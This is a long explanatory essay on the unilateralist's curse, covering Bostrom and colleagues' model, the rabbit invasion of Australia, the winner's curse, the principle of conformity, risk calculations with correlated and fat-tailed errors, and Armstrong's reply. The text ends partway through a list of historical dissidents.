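# The unilateralist's curse: deciding whether to act alone on your own judgment of the risk

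## What the unilateralist's curse is

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any member can act for all and each relies on their own estimate of whether acting is a good idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that the effect arises even among people who all want the common good. Their invented examples include a surprise party that one player reveals to the coach and a dangerous virus that one scientist mentions at a conference against his colleagues' wishes. They also give real examples, including the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia.

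### Thomas Austin's rabbits

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an English settler with an estate in Victoria, Australia, asked his family in England to send him rabbits to hunt. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) uses historical records and the genes of 187 rabbits to reconstruct what followed. A ship carrying 24 rabbits reached Melbourne on Christmas Day. Within three years the rabbits numbered in the thousands, and in 1865 Austin told a newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his own land. They advanced by about 100 kilometres a year and reached the west coast by 1906, the fastest spread on record for an introduced mammal.

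Nobody has managed to reverse the introduction of rabbits to Australia. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced*, Western Australia finished a 3,256-kilometre fence in 1907, but rabbits had already crossed into the state. Government scientists field-tested myxomatosis, a rabbit virus, in 1950. It killed rabbits very quickly until the survivors developed resistance. The same happened with a second virus after 1995, and rabbit numbers are rising again. The museum puts the cost to the Australian economy at more than $200 million a year.

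Other people could have done what Austin did. McLennan (2015), in *Australia's Rabbits*, names another landowner, Thomas Holt, who also imported rabbits for sport. The University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* reports at least 90 importations between 1788 and 1859, none of which led to an invasion. Those earlier rabbits were mostly domestic, tame and floppy-eared, whereas Austin's had wild ancestry. His shipment alone was enough to start the invasion. Of the 62 mainland rabbits that Alves and colleagues sampled, 57 belonged to a single genetic group that covered thousands of kilometres and traced back to the part of England where Austin's family had collected his rabbits.

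The case fits the theory less neatly than Bostrom and colleagues suggest. They repeat a remark attributed to Austin, that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their source is a 2007 magazine article, which is weak evidence of what he thought. If he did think so, he had some reason to, because seventy years of imports had done no harm. Every landowner in the country had the same evidence, so the mistake was probably a common one. Austin also wanted the hunting for himself, and that motive has to be left out to see how much damage honest disagreement can do by itself. The rabbits do illustrate well the danger of a step that many people can take, that needs only one of them, and that nobody can undo.

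### Why the most optimistic actor decides

Bostrom and colleagues call a situation unilateralist when each of several actors can undertake an initiative, or block it, whatever the others want. The initiative is simply the step in question, such as a publication, a release or a deployment. Their model of it has these parts:

- There are N able actors, meaning actors who could each carry out the initiative alone.
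- All of them have the same goal. Each wants the initiative to go ahead if, and only if, it would do more good than harm to everyone together. It makes no difference to its worth who carries it out.
- Nobody knows that worth, the true value V*. Each actor has a private estimate, which equals V* plus a random error, and one actor's error is independent of another's.
- Each actor goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero, and one actor going ahead is sufficient.

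The "common good" can mean several things here. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the 2013 working paper that preceded the published article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas count the wellbeing of all persons towards it. They leave open whether the distribution of wellbeing also matters, and whether some things have value apart from anyone's wellbeing. The argument holds on any of these readings, provided the actors are all trying to promote the same thing.

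The table illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Five actors estimate the value of a harmful initiative (V* = −1) and a beneficial one (V* = +1). Their errors cancel out exactly, so the group as a whole is neither optimistic nor pessimistic.

| Actor | Error | Estimate if V* = −1 | Estimate if V* = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.3 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| B | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.9 | +1.1 |
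| D | +0.4 | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| E | +1.3 | +0.3 | +2.3 |

When the initiative is harmful, four of the five see that it is, and the average of the five estimates is exactly right. E goes ahead anyway, and everyone suffers the harm. When the initiative is beneficial, A makes a mistake of the same size in the other direction and stays out, but this makes no difference because B, C, D and E all proceed. So the other actors can make up for one who is too cautious, but they can't stop one who is too optimistic.

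The highest estimate in the group therefore determines the outcome. That estimate tends to exceed the true value, and by more in larger groups, because each additional actor is another chance for a large overestimate. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that the pooled judgment of moderately competent people becomes more reliable as their number grows. Here, adding people hurts because the group in effect follows its most optimistic member instead of its pooled judgment.

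E's mistake in the table could occur even if every actor were unselfish and none were biased. Selfish actors cause a separate, older and more familiar problem, since what benefits one of them may harm the rest. E is no more prone to optimism than A, and on another question their errors might be reversed. In a footnote to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues distinguish the curse from optimism bias because, if people typically overrate an initiative, even a single actor is likely to go wrong. They add that where people typically underrate initiatives, the curse might usefully offset their pessimism for some group sizes, though they think such cases may be rare.

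The fourth part of the model, that each actor simply follows its own estimate, is an important assumption. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post on the game theory of the problem, accepts the formal result but points out that it concerns actors who act only on their own beliefs. Fully rational actors would not generally do that, because they would consider what being the one who wants to go ahead implies about their estimate. The curse therefore results from a common and natural way of deciding, and actors who decide differently can escape some or all of it.

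The problem is worse when a step is irreversible, but it arises with reversible steps too. The group wastes effort undoing them, and the harm may come before anyone notices. Actors who disagree might even spend their time doing and undoing the same thing.

### The winner's curse

Economists had long known of a closely related problem called the winner's curse. The winner of an auction tends to have overestimated the prize, because the highest estimate wins. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), written for the general reader when Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson won the economics prize, uses the example of a raw diamond that several dealers want to buy, cut and sell in pieces. The pieces will fetch the same price whoever sells them, but no dealer knows that price, and each keeps his own estimate secret. The dealer who wins learns that all the others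 thought the stone was worth less, so he may well have paid too much.

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, produced the effect in a classroom. They had 419 business students bid on lots of coins and paper clips, each worth $8.00, though the students did not know this. The students' average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01 to the winner. In 22 of the 48 auctions, the typical winning bid was below $8.00, and the winner came out ahead. Still, the average loss supports the claim that a group can overshoot because of the member with the highest estimate, even when its average member does not. Bazerman and Samuelson also concluded that the curse worsens with the number of bidders and with uncertainty about the value of the prize, and one would predict the same for unilateralists.

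The two curses have the same structure, as Bostrom and colleagues note, and differ in what the actors are after. A bidder wants to buy if buying is good for the bidder. An actor in a unilateralist situation wants to go ahead if going ahead is good for everyone. (Economists say that the diamond has a "common value", which is a slightly treacherous phrase in this context. It means that the stone is worth the same to any dealer who gets it, and only one does.)

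This difference in aims comes with a difference in who bears the loss from a mistake. A dealer who overrates a diamond bears the loss himself, so he has good reason to be more careful next time. But when an actor overrates an initiative that affects everyone, most of the loss falls on other people. McLennan recounts that in the early 1880s, more than twenty years after Austin released his rabbits, a pastoralist named James Cudmore reported that rabbits had cut his wool clip by 80 per cent.

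Auction theory also offers the beginnings of a remedy. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' summary of Wilson's work, bidders in such an auction should bid below their best estimate of the value, and further below it the greater the uncertainty. The dealer can do this without finding out what the others think, by asking what the diamond is likely to be worth if his bid turns out to be the highest.

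### The principle of conformity

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, extended this reasoning from auctions to the common good. A draft of their paper must have existed by 2012, since Armstrong (2012) presents his report, *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, as an addendum to it. The working paper followed in 2013, and Bostrom and colleagues published the final version in *Social Epistemology* in January 2016.

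Both versions contain the same model and the same proposal, the principle of conformity. Its instruction to people acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation is to "reduce your likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative". The reduction should be just large enough that, if everyone in such situations made it, one could expect the group to act neither too often nor too rarely. The name is a little misleading, because the principle does not require anyone to believe what the majority believes, and one actor may still go ahead with an initiative that looks good enough.

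Bostrom and colleagues describe three routes to compliance, and think that the circumstances decide which is best.

The actors can **share their data and reasoning** before they settle on an estimate, in the hope that this resolves their disagreement. Had E in the table seen what the other four had seen, E would probably have stayed out. Sharing information is the natural place to start, but talking takes time, and the actors may not know who the others are. Sometimes the disputed initiative is to disclose a piece of information, so consulting widely would itself disclose it. Well-informed people also often still disagree after talking at length.

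An actor who cannot consult anyone can still correct its own estimate, as Wilson's bidder does. The actor supposes that its estimate is the highest and that everyone else has decided against the initiative, then works out what the initiative is probably worth in that case. This requires only some idea of how many others there are and how unreliable the estimates may be. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often carry out the full calculation, partly because people seldom have a single number for the value of a real initiative.

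**Deferring in action** means that the actor keeps its own opinion but leaves the decision to a law, an institution or a vote. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". It is the only one of the three approaches that doesn't require the actor to change its mind, so an actor can follow it while still convinced that the group is wrong.

The published article differs from the 2013 working paper mostly in its examples and in the objections it discusses. Bostrom and colleagues added cases from journalism, atomic physics, genetic engineering and the United Nations Security Council. They shortened their reply to the objection that people who refused to conform have contributed a good deal to history, and they dropped a discussion of whether the principle would help groups that are already too powerful. They also removed a suggestion that seems worth keeping, which is that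 one may have moral reason to work for institutions that make unilateralist situations less likely to arise, especially where the effects would be global.

This principle is so general that whoever applies it has to work out most of the details. They would have to answer roughly the following questions, whether they are a laboratory with a hazardous result, a scientist whose colleagues have agreed to hold back, a government able to cool the planet, or a company with an AI model ready for release. It is best to answer the questions in this order, because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary.

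1. How many others could take this step, how far might their estimates stray, and how likely is it, given both, that somebody takes it even if it is harmful?
2. Does the argument apply at all? The others may be holding back for reasons unrelated to the merits of the step, or the group may already be too reluctant to act.
3. If there is no way of asking anyone, how good must the initiative look before it is right to go ahead, and do people in that position really hold themselves to such a threshold?
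4. If the others can be asked, how does one obtain their independent judgment and not an echo of whoever spoke first?
5. If they still disagree, what rule should decide between them without giving every member the power to stop everything?

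## How likely a harmful step is to be taken

In the model, an initiative is harmful if its true value, V*, is below zero. An actor goes ahead with a harmful initiative only if it overestimates that value by more than −V*, because a smaller error leaves its estimate below zero. If V* is −1, for instance, the actor has to overestimate it by more than 1.

The probability of an error that large depends on the distribution of the errors, F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is x or less. F(−V*) is then the probability that one actor's error is too small to mislead the actor into going ahead. The probability that one actor wrongly goes ahead is p = 1 − F(−V*).

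The group avoids the harm only if all N actors stay out. Because their errors are independent, the probability of this is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability P that at least one of them goes ahead is whatever remains:

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

The formula above holds wherever one mistake is enough to cause harm. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) applies it to an alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate against a suspected attacker. If there has been no attack, and each of n members wrongly votes to retaliate with probability q, the chance of accidental retaliation is the binomial probability that enough members err at once. When one vote is enough, this probability is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

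To calculate probabilities, Bostrom and colleagues choose a normal distribution (bell curve) for F, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of errors lie between −1 and +1. For an initiative with V* = −1, F(1) is 0.841, which gives the following results.

| Able actors (N) | Chance that all stay out | Chance that somebody goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
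| 2 | 71% | 29% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 5 | 42% | 58% |
| 10 | 18% | 82% |
| 20 | 3% | 97% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% at four actors, but this is due to rounding. Each actor in the bottom row is as reliable as the one in the top row. Most of the increase in risk comes from the first few added actors. The second actor adds 13 percentage points, while the twentieth adds less than one.

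In an endnote to the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that P approaches 1 as the group grows, because any number below 1 shrinks towards zero when repeatedly multiplied by itself. The exception is an initiative so bad that nobody could misjudge it by enough to take it. F(−V*) is then exactly 1, and the risk is zero for a group of any size. The proof, like the table, assumes that every actor follows its own estimate. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers fully rational actors instead, and among them the risk may level off well short of certainty, or even fall, as the group grows.

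### The spread of the errors and what they have in common

For a given number of actors, the probability that a harmful step is taken depends only on the ratio of V* to the spread of the errors. With five actors and V* = −1, reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 58% to about 11%, while increasing it to 2 raises the risk to about 84%. The 11% risk is below the 16% that a single actor would run with a standard deviation of 1. Better information can therefore reduce the risk more than leaving the decision to one person, which matters when nobody can reduce the number of actors able to take the step.

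The assumption that errors are independent is harder to believe. People who assess the same initiative have often read the same papers, trained in the same departments and relied on the same data. Suppose that half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of each actor's error comes from a mistake all five share, and the other half is independent. Each actor is as reliable as before, but the risk falls from 58% to about 41%, because their partly shared errors leave fewer separate chances for a large overestimate. If their errors were identical, the risk would be 16%, the same as for one actor.

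That 41% is an average of very different cases. The chance that somebody goes ahead is about 87% if the common mistake is one standard deviation too favourable, and about 4% if it is one standard deviation too unfavourable. Nobody in the group can tell which case they are in. The comparison also assumes that the common mistake replaces part of each actor's private error, keeping the total error fixed. If a common mistake of the same size is instead added to the original private errors, the risk is about 55%, only slightly below 58%.

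When estimates are averaged, N overlapping ones are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two errors. This standard formula gives 1.7 for five actors with half their error variance in common. It doesn't apply to the unilateralist's curse, which depends on the highest estimate. The five actors' risk of 41% is about the same as that of three independent actors with the same spread. Putting 1.7 into the table's formula would badly underestimate the risk, at 25%.

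Some of the best measurements of overlap come from AI models, because researchers can ask many of them the same questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. For a typical model, about 91% of the variance in its errors came from mistakes it repeated every time it was asked the same question. The errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.59.

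Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the forecasts of three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. In the five-actor example, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.77 lowers the risk from about 51% to about 32%.

The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how similarly the models reason. Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is always 0 or 1. Two forecasters who answered "about 50%" to everything would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they had reasoned independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general point that whether agreement is "too much" always depends on how one defines independence. If two models both succeed on easy questions and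 fail on hard ones, they will agree more often than their separate success rates predict, even if they are unrelated.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, ran a simulation structured much like the curse. Up to twenty firms use randomly chosen language models to rank applicants for a job, and each firm interviews its top quarter. An applicant needs only one firm to offer an interview, just as an initiative needs only one actor to go ahead. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, the chance of getting no interview from twenty firms would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. In the simulation, around 20% of applicants got none, which is what five or six independent firms would produce. Part of this agreement is legitimate, since two models may both give an unsuitable applicant a low rank. Still, the result suggests that the number of actors able to take a step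 can be a poor guide to the number of separate judgments.

### How much harm to expect

So far the harm has been the same size throughout. A decision-maker also needs to know which harmful initiatives do the most damage on average, which means multiplying each one's probability by its harm. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as the certainty of killing 120, even though the probability sounds negligible.

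In the model, the expected loss is −V* × P. With five actors and normal errors, the loss is near zero for slightly harmful initiatives, which somebody nearly always undertakes but which do little harm. It peaks at about 0.58 when V* is close to −1, then falls steeply to 0.22 at −2 and 0.02 at −3, because it is rare for any of the five to mistake something that bad for a benefit. With twenty actors, the curve has the same shape, but the peak is roughly twice as high and occurs at about −1.4.

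This reassuring result depends on assuming that errors follow a normal distribution, which has very thin tails, so large errors are extraordinarily rare. Under that assumption, the curse regularly leads to moderately bad decisions but almost never to disasters.

Large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, even in careful work. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. The two measurements differed by more than five times their combined stated uncertainty in 2% of pairs in medicine and 12% of pairs in the comparisons between laboratories. If the errors were normal and the scientists had judged their uncertainties correctly, about 6 pairs in 10 million would differ by that much. The data fitted Student-t distributions, which have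 fatter tails than the normal distribution. The tails were often close to those of the Cauchy distribution, which are the fattest in common use.

The next table repeats the five-actor calculation with normal errors and with a Student-t distribution in Bailey's range (two degrees of freedom and a scale of 1).

| True value (V*) | Risk, normal errors | Expected loss | Risk, fat-tailed errors | Expected loss |
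|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 84% | 0.42 | 87% | 0.43 |
| −1 | 58% | 0.58 | 69% | 0.69 |
| −2 | 11% | 0.22 | 38% | 0.76 |
| −3 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 22% | 0.65 |
| −5 | about 1 in 700,000 | below 0.0001 | 9% | 0.45 |
| −10 | practically zero | practically zero | 2.4% | 0.24 |

The choice of error distribution makes little difference for mildly harmful initiatives but a large one at V* = −10, where the expected loss under the fat-tailed distribution is still more than a third of its value at V* = −1. With Cauchy errors, the expected loss would keep rising towards about 1.6 as the harm grew, because the probability of a mistake would fall only in inverse proportion to the size of the harm.

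Bailey's scientists were measuring things like particle masses and the effects of drugs, with instruments and established methods. Errors in estimating the worth of an unprecedented initiative seem unlikely to have thinner tails. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) gives one reason to expect fat tails, which is that a risk assessment can rest on a faulty argument. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if so, then the probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. An estimate of an initiative's value is likewise usually about as good as its author believes, but occasionally worthless because the argument behind it is flawed.

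Larger harms are also no less likely if the spread of people's errors grows in proportion to the stakes, because the ratio of V* to the spread stays the same. Five actors who have a 58% chance of mistakenly causing a harm of 1 would have the same chance of causing a harm of 1,000. Fortuna and Bertalanič's models made errors of this kind. Their median answer was wrong by a factor of about 70, and an error that multiplies the answer is bigger in absolute terms when the quantity is bigger. These were mostly small models answering puzzle-like questions, so the size of the factor may not carry over to human experts. The tendency for errors to grow with the quantity might well carry over, at least for initiatives such as a new technology, which could turn out very well or very badly and has little precedent.

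### What free individual action gets right

Adding actors makes a group less likely to miss a beneficial initiative. The group misses out only if every actor underrates the initiative by enough to stay out, which has probability F(−V*)^N. With normal errors and V* = +1, a single actor would miss the benefit 16% of the time, and five independent actors would miss it about once in 10,000 times. Even if the initiative is barely worthwhile, all five stay out only about one time in 32. The expected loss from missed benefits is at most about 0.003, around 200 times smaller than the peak loss from harmful initiatives.

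Shared errors weaken this protection. If half the error variance is common to all five actors, they still miss an initiative with V* = +1 only about 1.5% of the time.

Whether it is good or bad to have many actors who can each act alone depends on what sort of initiatives come up. In the simplest case, every initiative has a true value of either +1 or −1, and the actors' errors in judging it are independent and normally distributed. Five such actors do better than a single decision-maker if fewer than about 27% of the initiatives are harmful. Above that share, the extra harm outweighs the extra benefits. Above about 63%, they do worse than a rule that nobody may ever act.

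The same calculation gives the share of undertaken initiatives that are harmful, which is what an outsider would see. If half of all proposed initiatives are harmful, about 37% of those undertaken will be harmful when any of five actors can act alone, compared with 16% when there is a single decision-maker. If 90% of proposals are harmful, the figures are 84% and 63%. Anyone applying the formula therefore needs a rough estimate of the share of proposals that are harmful, though the formula doesn't include it.

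### Irreversible steps and repeated chances

The formula applies when each actor decides only once. In practice, an actor who decides against an initiative this year can reconsider it next year. If actors form fresh and independent estimates each time, each further review raises the risk as much as adding another actor would. One person who considers a harmful initiative (V* = −1) five times has a 58% chance of eventually going ahead, the same as the chance that at least one of five people goes ahead after considering it once. If five people each consider it once a year for four years, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 97%.

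This is a worst case because it assumes that people judge the risk afresh every year. Someone who returns to the same evidence will tend to repeat the same error, and new evidence ought to reduce the spread of judgments. But more people may become able to act as a technique gets cheaper, and the risk continues for as long as anyone can still act.

Those who act first may also have the least evidence. Stickler and colleagues (2023) model actors who gather evidence from both shared and private observations, and who each decide once that evidence passes a set level. In their model, early decisions are less likely to be correct than later ones. If a step needs only one actor, an early decision in favour settles the matter before slower actors have finished gathering evidence.

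How much this matters depends on whether the group can undo the step. If it can't, going ahead settles the question for everyone, whereas the group can always reconsider a refusal.

OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. In its example, an owner can clear a forest for farming now or wait to learn whether the forest is valuable. If the owner waits and the forest turns out to be valuable, keeping it is worth 320 and clearing it 140. If it turns out to be ordinary, keeping it is worth 60 and clearing it is still worth 140. An owner who waits can choose the better option in either case, whereas clearing the forest at once rules out keeping it. An irreversible step should therefore look more than just worthwhile before anyone takes it now.

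The OECD adds two qualifications: delay gains nothing if there is nothing more to learn, and irreversibility comes in degrees, as when a cleared forest grows back with different species. Delay can also do irreversible damage, and the OECD gives global warming as an example.

The forest has one owner, but in a unilateralist situation the whole group shares the option to wait, and any member can end it by acting. An actor who waits for better evidence therefore benefits only if the others wait too. For a harmful initiative, the chance that they all wait is again F(−V*)^N, and it shrinks with each round of decisions.

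### Getting rough values

Since nobody knows V*, an actor can use the formula by supposing that the initiative is harmful to a specific degree, such as one standard deviation below zero, and calculating how likely somebody would be to go ahead. This requires estimating the number of actors who could take the step, the spread of their errors and how much those errors overlap.

The **number of able actors** should be a count of separate decisions, not people. A laboratory of thirty people counts as one actor if its director controls every publication, but as thirty if any member could post the result online. An actor may not know of the others, so it makes sense to use both a low and a high estimate.

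Asking several people separately for their estimates and comparing the answers gives an estimate of **the spread**, but it captures only the part of the error they don't share. If half the error variance is common to all of them, their estimates will differ by only about 70% as much as the total error would suggest, and close agreement might mean only that everyone has made the same mistake. Where people state their own uncertainty, Bailey's figures indicate how much to widen it. To cover 95% of the disagreements between medical studies, he needed 3.5 standard uncertainties, compared with about 2 for a normal distribution, and for the comparisons between laboratories he needed 9.

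People seldom measure **the overlap** directly. Spiro's range of 0.1 to 0.3 is a reasonable start for people who work separately. For those who rely on the same few studies or consult the same AI model, about 0.5 or more seems right, but that is a guess.

A prior estimate of the share of initiatives that are harmful has to come from the record of similar ones, but it is easy to misjudge which ones are similar. Australia's landowners could look back on seventy years of harmless rabbit imports, but most of those rabbits were tame, so the record was a poor guide to what wild rabbits would do.

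As an invented example, suppose a laboratory has a hazardous result that it thinks five to ten groups could publish. Its advisers' estimates of the value of publishing have a standard deviation of 0.7. Because the advisers have all read the same papers, the laboratory assumes that half the error variance is common, which makes the total standard deviation about 1. If the true value of publication is −1, the chance that somebody publishes is between 41% and 54%, compared with 58% to 82% if the errors were independent. If the laboratory also believes that about half of such results are harmful to publish and the other half equally beneficial, it should expect roughly a third of the published results to do harm. If the errors had fat tails, both the chance of publication and the share that do harm would be higher for the most dangerous results.

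## When the argument does not apply

The chance that somebody takes a harmful step is worth calculating only if the situation resembles the model. People often bring up the unilateralist's curse to stop somebody else from acting, and the argument is easy to misuse, because almost any original act looks unilateral to those who dislike it. Anyone who wants to use it against another person should first be able to answer yes to six questions:

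1. Do the people who could take the step all want the common good, and mean roughly the same thing by it?
2. Could several of them really take it?
3. Did they judge it at least partly independently?
4. Is it enough for one of them to act?
5. Would the effect be hard to undo?
6. Are they free of strong pressure that already holds them back?

The curse does not arise if the actors' aims conflict, if only one of them can act, if they all rely on the same judgment, or if the action needs everyone's help. It does less damage if the effect is easy to undo. Correcting for it may do more harm than good if people are already under pressure to hold back.

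*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning on behalf of AI systems that might have morally significant mental states, uses a similar list of conditions. It points out that they don't have to hold perfectly for the curse to arise, so whether they hold will usually be a matter of degree.

### What other people's restraint shows

The curse gives an actor a reason to hesitate because the others' restraint is evidence that the actor is wrong. Suppose five scientists could each publish a result that, before anyone considers it, is equally likely to do good or harm. Each scientist judges which it would do correctly three times in four, and one of them thinks it would do good. If the other four have independently concluded that it would do harm, the chance that she is right is only about 4%. If just one of them has considered the question and concluded that it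 would do harm, the chance is 50%. If none of them has considered it, the chance is still 75%. The other four are silent in all three cases, so she needs to know why they are silent to tell which probability applies.

The argument may not apply when the actors have conflicting aims. Bostrom and colleagues include the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council among their examples, though they accept that some vetoes reflect national interests. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying it would impede peace talks. Another government learns something about the resolution's likely effects if it believes this explanation, but very little if it thinks the United States was protecting an ally.

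The argument also does not apply when a group's shared goal is bad for everyone else. In the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. The bosses may sincerely believe that they serve the common good. If they followed the principle of conformity, each would be slower to leave, and the cartel would last longer.

The others may also have stayed out because they couldn't act. The working paper discusses whether the principle would have required Galileo to obey the Catholic Church and stop promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. In a note, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that Galileo may not have been in a true unilateralist situation, because it is unclear whether many other people could have done what he did.

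The opposite mistake is to count too few able actors. Some people can't take a step today because they judged it harmful years ago and never acquired the means. Bostrom and colleagues raise this as a difficulty in deciding who should vote, but it matters here too. Someone who seems to be the only person able to take the step may be alone because everyone else decided against it.

Judgments that people have copied from each other are weak evidence as well. Suppose nine people in ten take their opinion on some question from the same teacher. An act that the teacher opposes will look like defiance of a 90% majority, although the majority amounts to one judgment. If the remaining tenth follow many different authorities and still agree that the teacher is wrong, their agreement may be the better evidence. (Shared errors also make it less likely that anyone takes a harmful step in the first place,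 as the arithmetic of correlated errors showed.)

### Steps that need help and steps that others can refuse

Many steps that one person can begin won't have any effect without other people. A writer can publish a book alone, for example, but it will change little unless readers accept what it says.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes an intermediate case, a political movement that no single advocate could start but any two could. If each of ten advocates has an independent 10% chance of wrongly favouring the movement, there is a 65% chance that at least one does, a 26% chance that at least two do, and a 7% chance that at least three do. Requiring even one other supporter therefore removes much of the danger, but not all of it.

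When a step needs everyone's cooperation, the problem is reversed, because a lone objector can decide for the whole group. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr. The goddess of the underworld agreed to release him if every object, alive or dead, wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed. In such cases, it would be a mistake to call the step's supporters unilateralists.

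According to *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, freedom to act alone can also be good overall when the possible harm is minor and easy to reverse, or when the actor bears the downsides and everyone shares the benefits.

Some people call the second kind of case the "unilateralist's gift". In open-source software, for example, anyone can publish a better program for others to use, and it is hard to stop them. It is much harder to make everyone's software worse, because even if the most optimistic programmer publishes a bad program, users can ignore it and keep the one they have.

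A good practical test of whether the argument applies is whether the people affected can refuse. A badly designed mosquito net harms only those who buy it, and they can stop using it. A gene drive is a technique that makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but that it could also spread the gene through a whole population. People who live among the mosquitoes can't opt out, even if the release is well intended.

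Where the gift applies, telling people to wait for agreement does harm. Too little of this work usually gets done already, because the person who does it bears the burden. The gift is limited, though, because if anyone can supply a benefit, somebody else may soon do so, which makes each person's contribution less valuable. And some things, such as a common technical standard for the internet, are worth little until many people adopt them together.

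### Armstrong's reply: later filters

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. He thinks societies often manage the curse without anyone having to correct their own judgment, because other people check each person's action later.

Armstrong's clearest example is a researcher whose computer search for drugs finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might also have side effects. Many rivals are searching too, so the researcher who wants to proceed may be the one who has overrated a molecule. Armstrong says the researcher should almost certainly send the molecule on to the next stage anyway, because many later stages of drug development are devoted to finding side effects and dangers.

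The earlier arithmetic supports him. If later tests catch nine harmful projects in ten, however keen their supporters are, the 58% risk from five actors falls to about 6%. Later tests can't correct excessive caution at the start, because nobody tests a molecule that its discoverer has thrown away.

Armstrong makes a similar point about markets. Most people think a typical new business idea is worthless, and they are usually right. The curse therefore gives entrepreneurs good reason to expect that they are likely to fail. It is still a poor argument against entrepreneurship, because a market economy depends on people trying such ideas, and investors and customers can turn down the bad ones. He adds that courts, politics and universities also use people's biases by setting them against each other.

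He relates this to an idea he associates with the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, that institutions embody a collective wisdom about what tends to go wrong. If institutions adapt to past problems, however, they will be least reliable where the past is a poor guide. Armstrong names three areas where individuals still need to take the curse into account:

- **Tail risks**, meaning small chances of extreme harm. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When challenged, the researchers relied on internal reviews, on reviewers with similar priorities and on general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. Those safeguards suit ordinary research, and there is no reason to think that anyone designed them for a possible pandemic. Because data on such disasters are scarce, people also have to rely on models and reach very different conclusions,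 which makes the curse worse.
- **Under-regulated areas.** Governments in the 1920s had little ability to detect and control pollution, so nobody was likely to catch the mistake when a manufacturer put lead in petrol. Its designer should therefore have taken much more care. The same applies today wherever a company knows that its regulator is corrupt, badly run or under the industry's influence.
- **New technologies**, for which there are often no rules at all. A large technology company can release a product to a huge number of people at once. If the product is popular but harms a large group, for instance by automating an entire profession, governments are unlikely to ban it afterwards. Armstrong thinks that smaller companies have less reason to worry, because governments can more easily regulate their products later.

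He puts future AI, as distinct from the AI of 2016, in all three.

This is a useful correction to the original argument, but a later check helps only if it comes before the harm and doesn't repeat the original mistake. Reviewers who share the researchers' priorities will tend to share their errors, and a virus can escape from a laboratory before anybody reviews the paper. Company size also seems a less reliable guide than Armstrong suggests, since a small company can publish something that others copy within hours. Leaded petrol shows what can happen when there is no filter, but it is not a clear case of the curse, because its makers stood to profit from it.

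### The historical record

If the principle of conformity is good advice, we would expect history to have gone better if people had followed it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that this is far from clear. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks and dissidents, whose contemporaries were hostile and whose institutions tried to suppress them. In the working paper, they call it "embarrassing" that their argument seems to imply Galileo should have given in. The published article omits Galileo but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War.

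Some critics conclude that the curse is mostly good. They can point to these four people, among many others:

- Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm
- Oskar Schindler, who saved about 1,200 Jews from the Nazis
- Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands
- Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery in the American South

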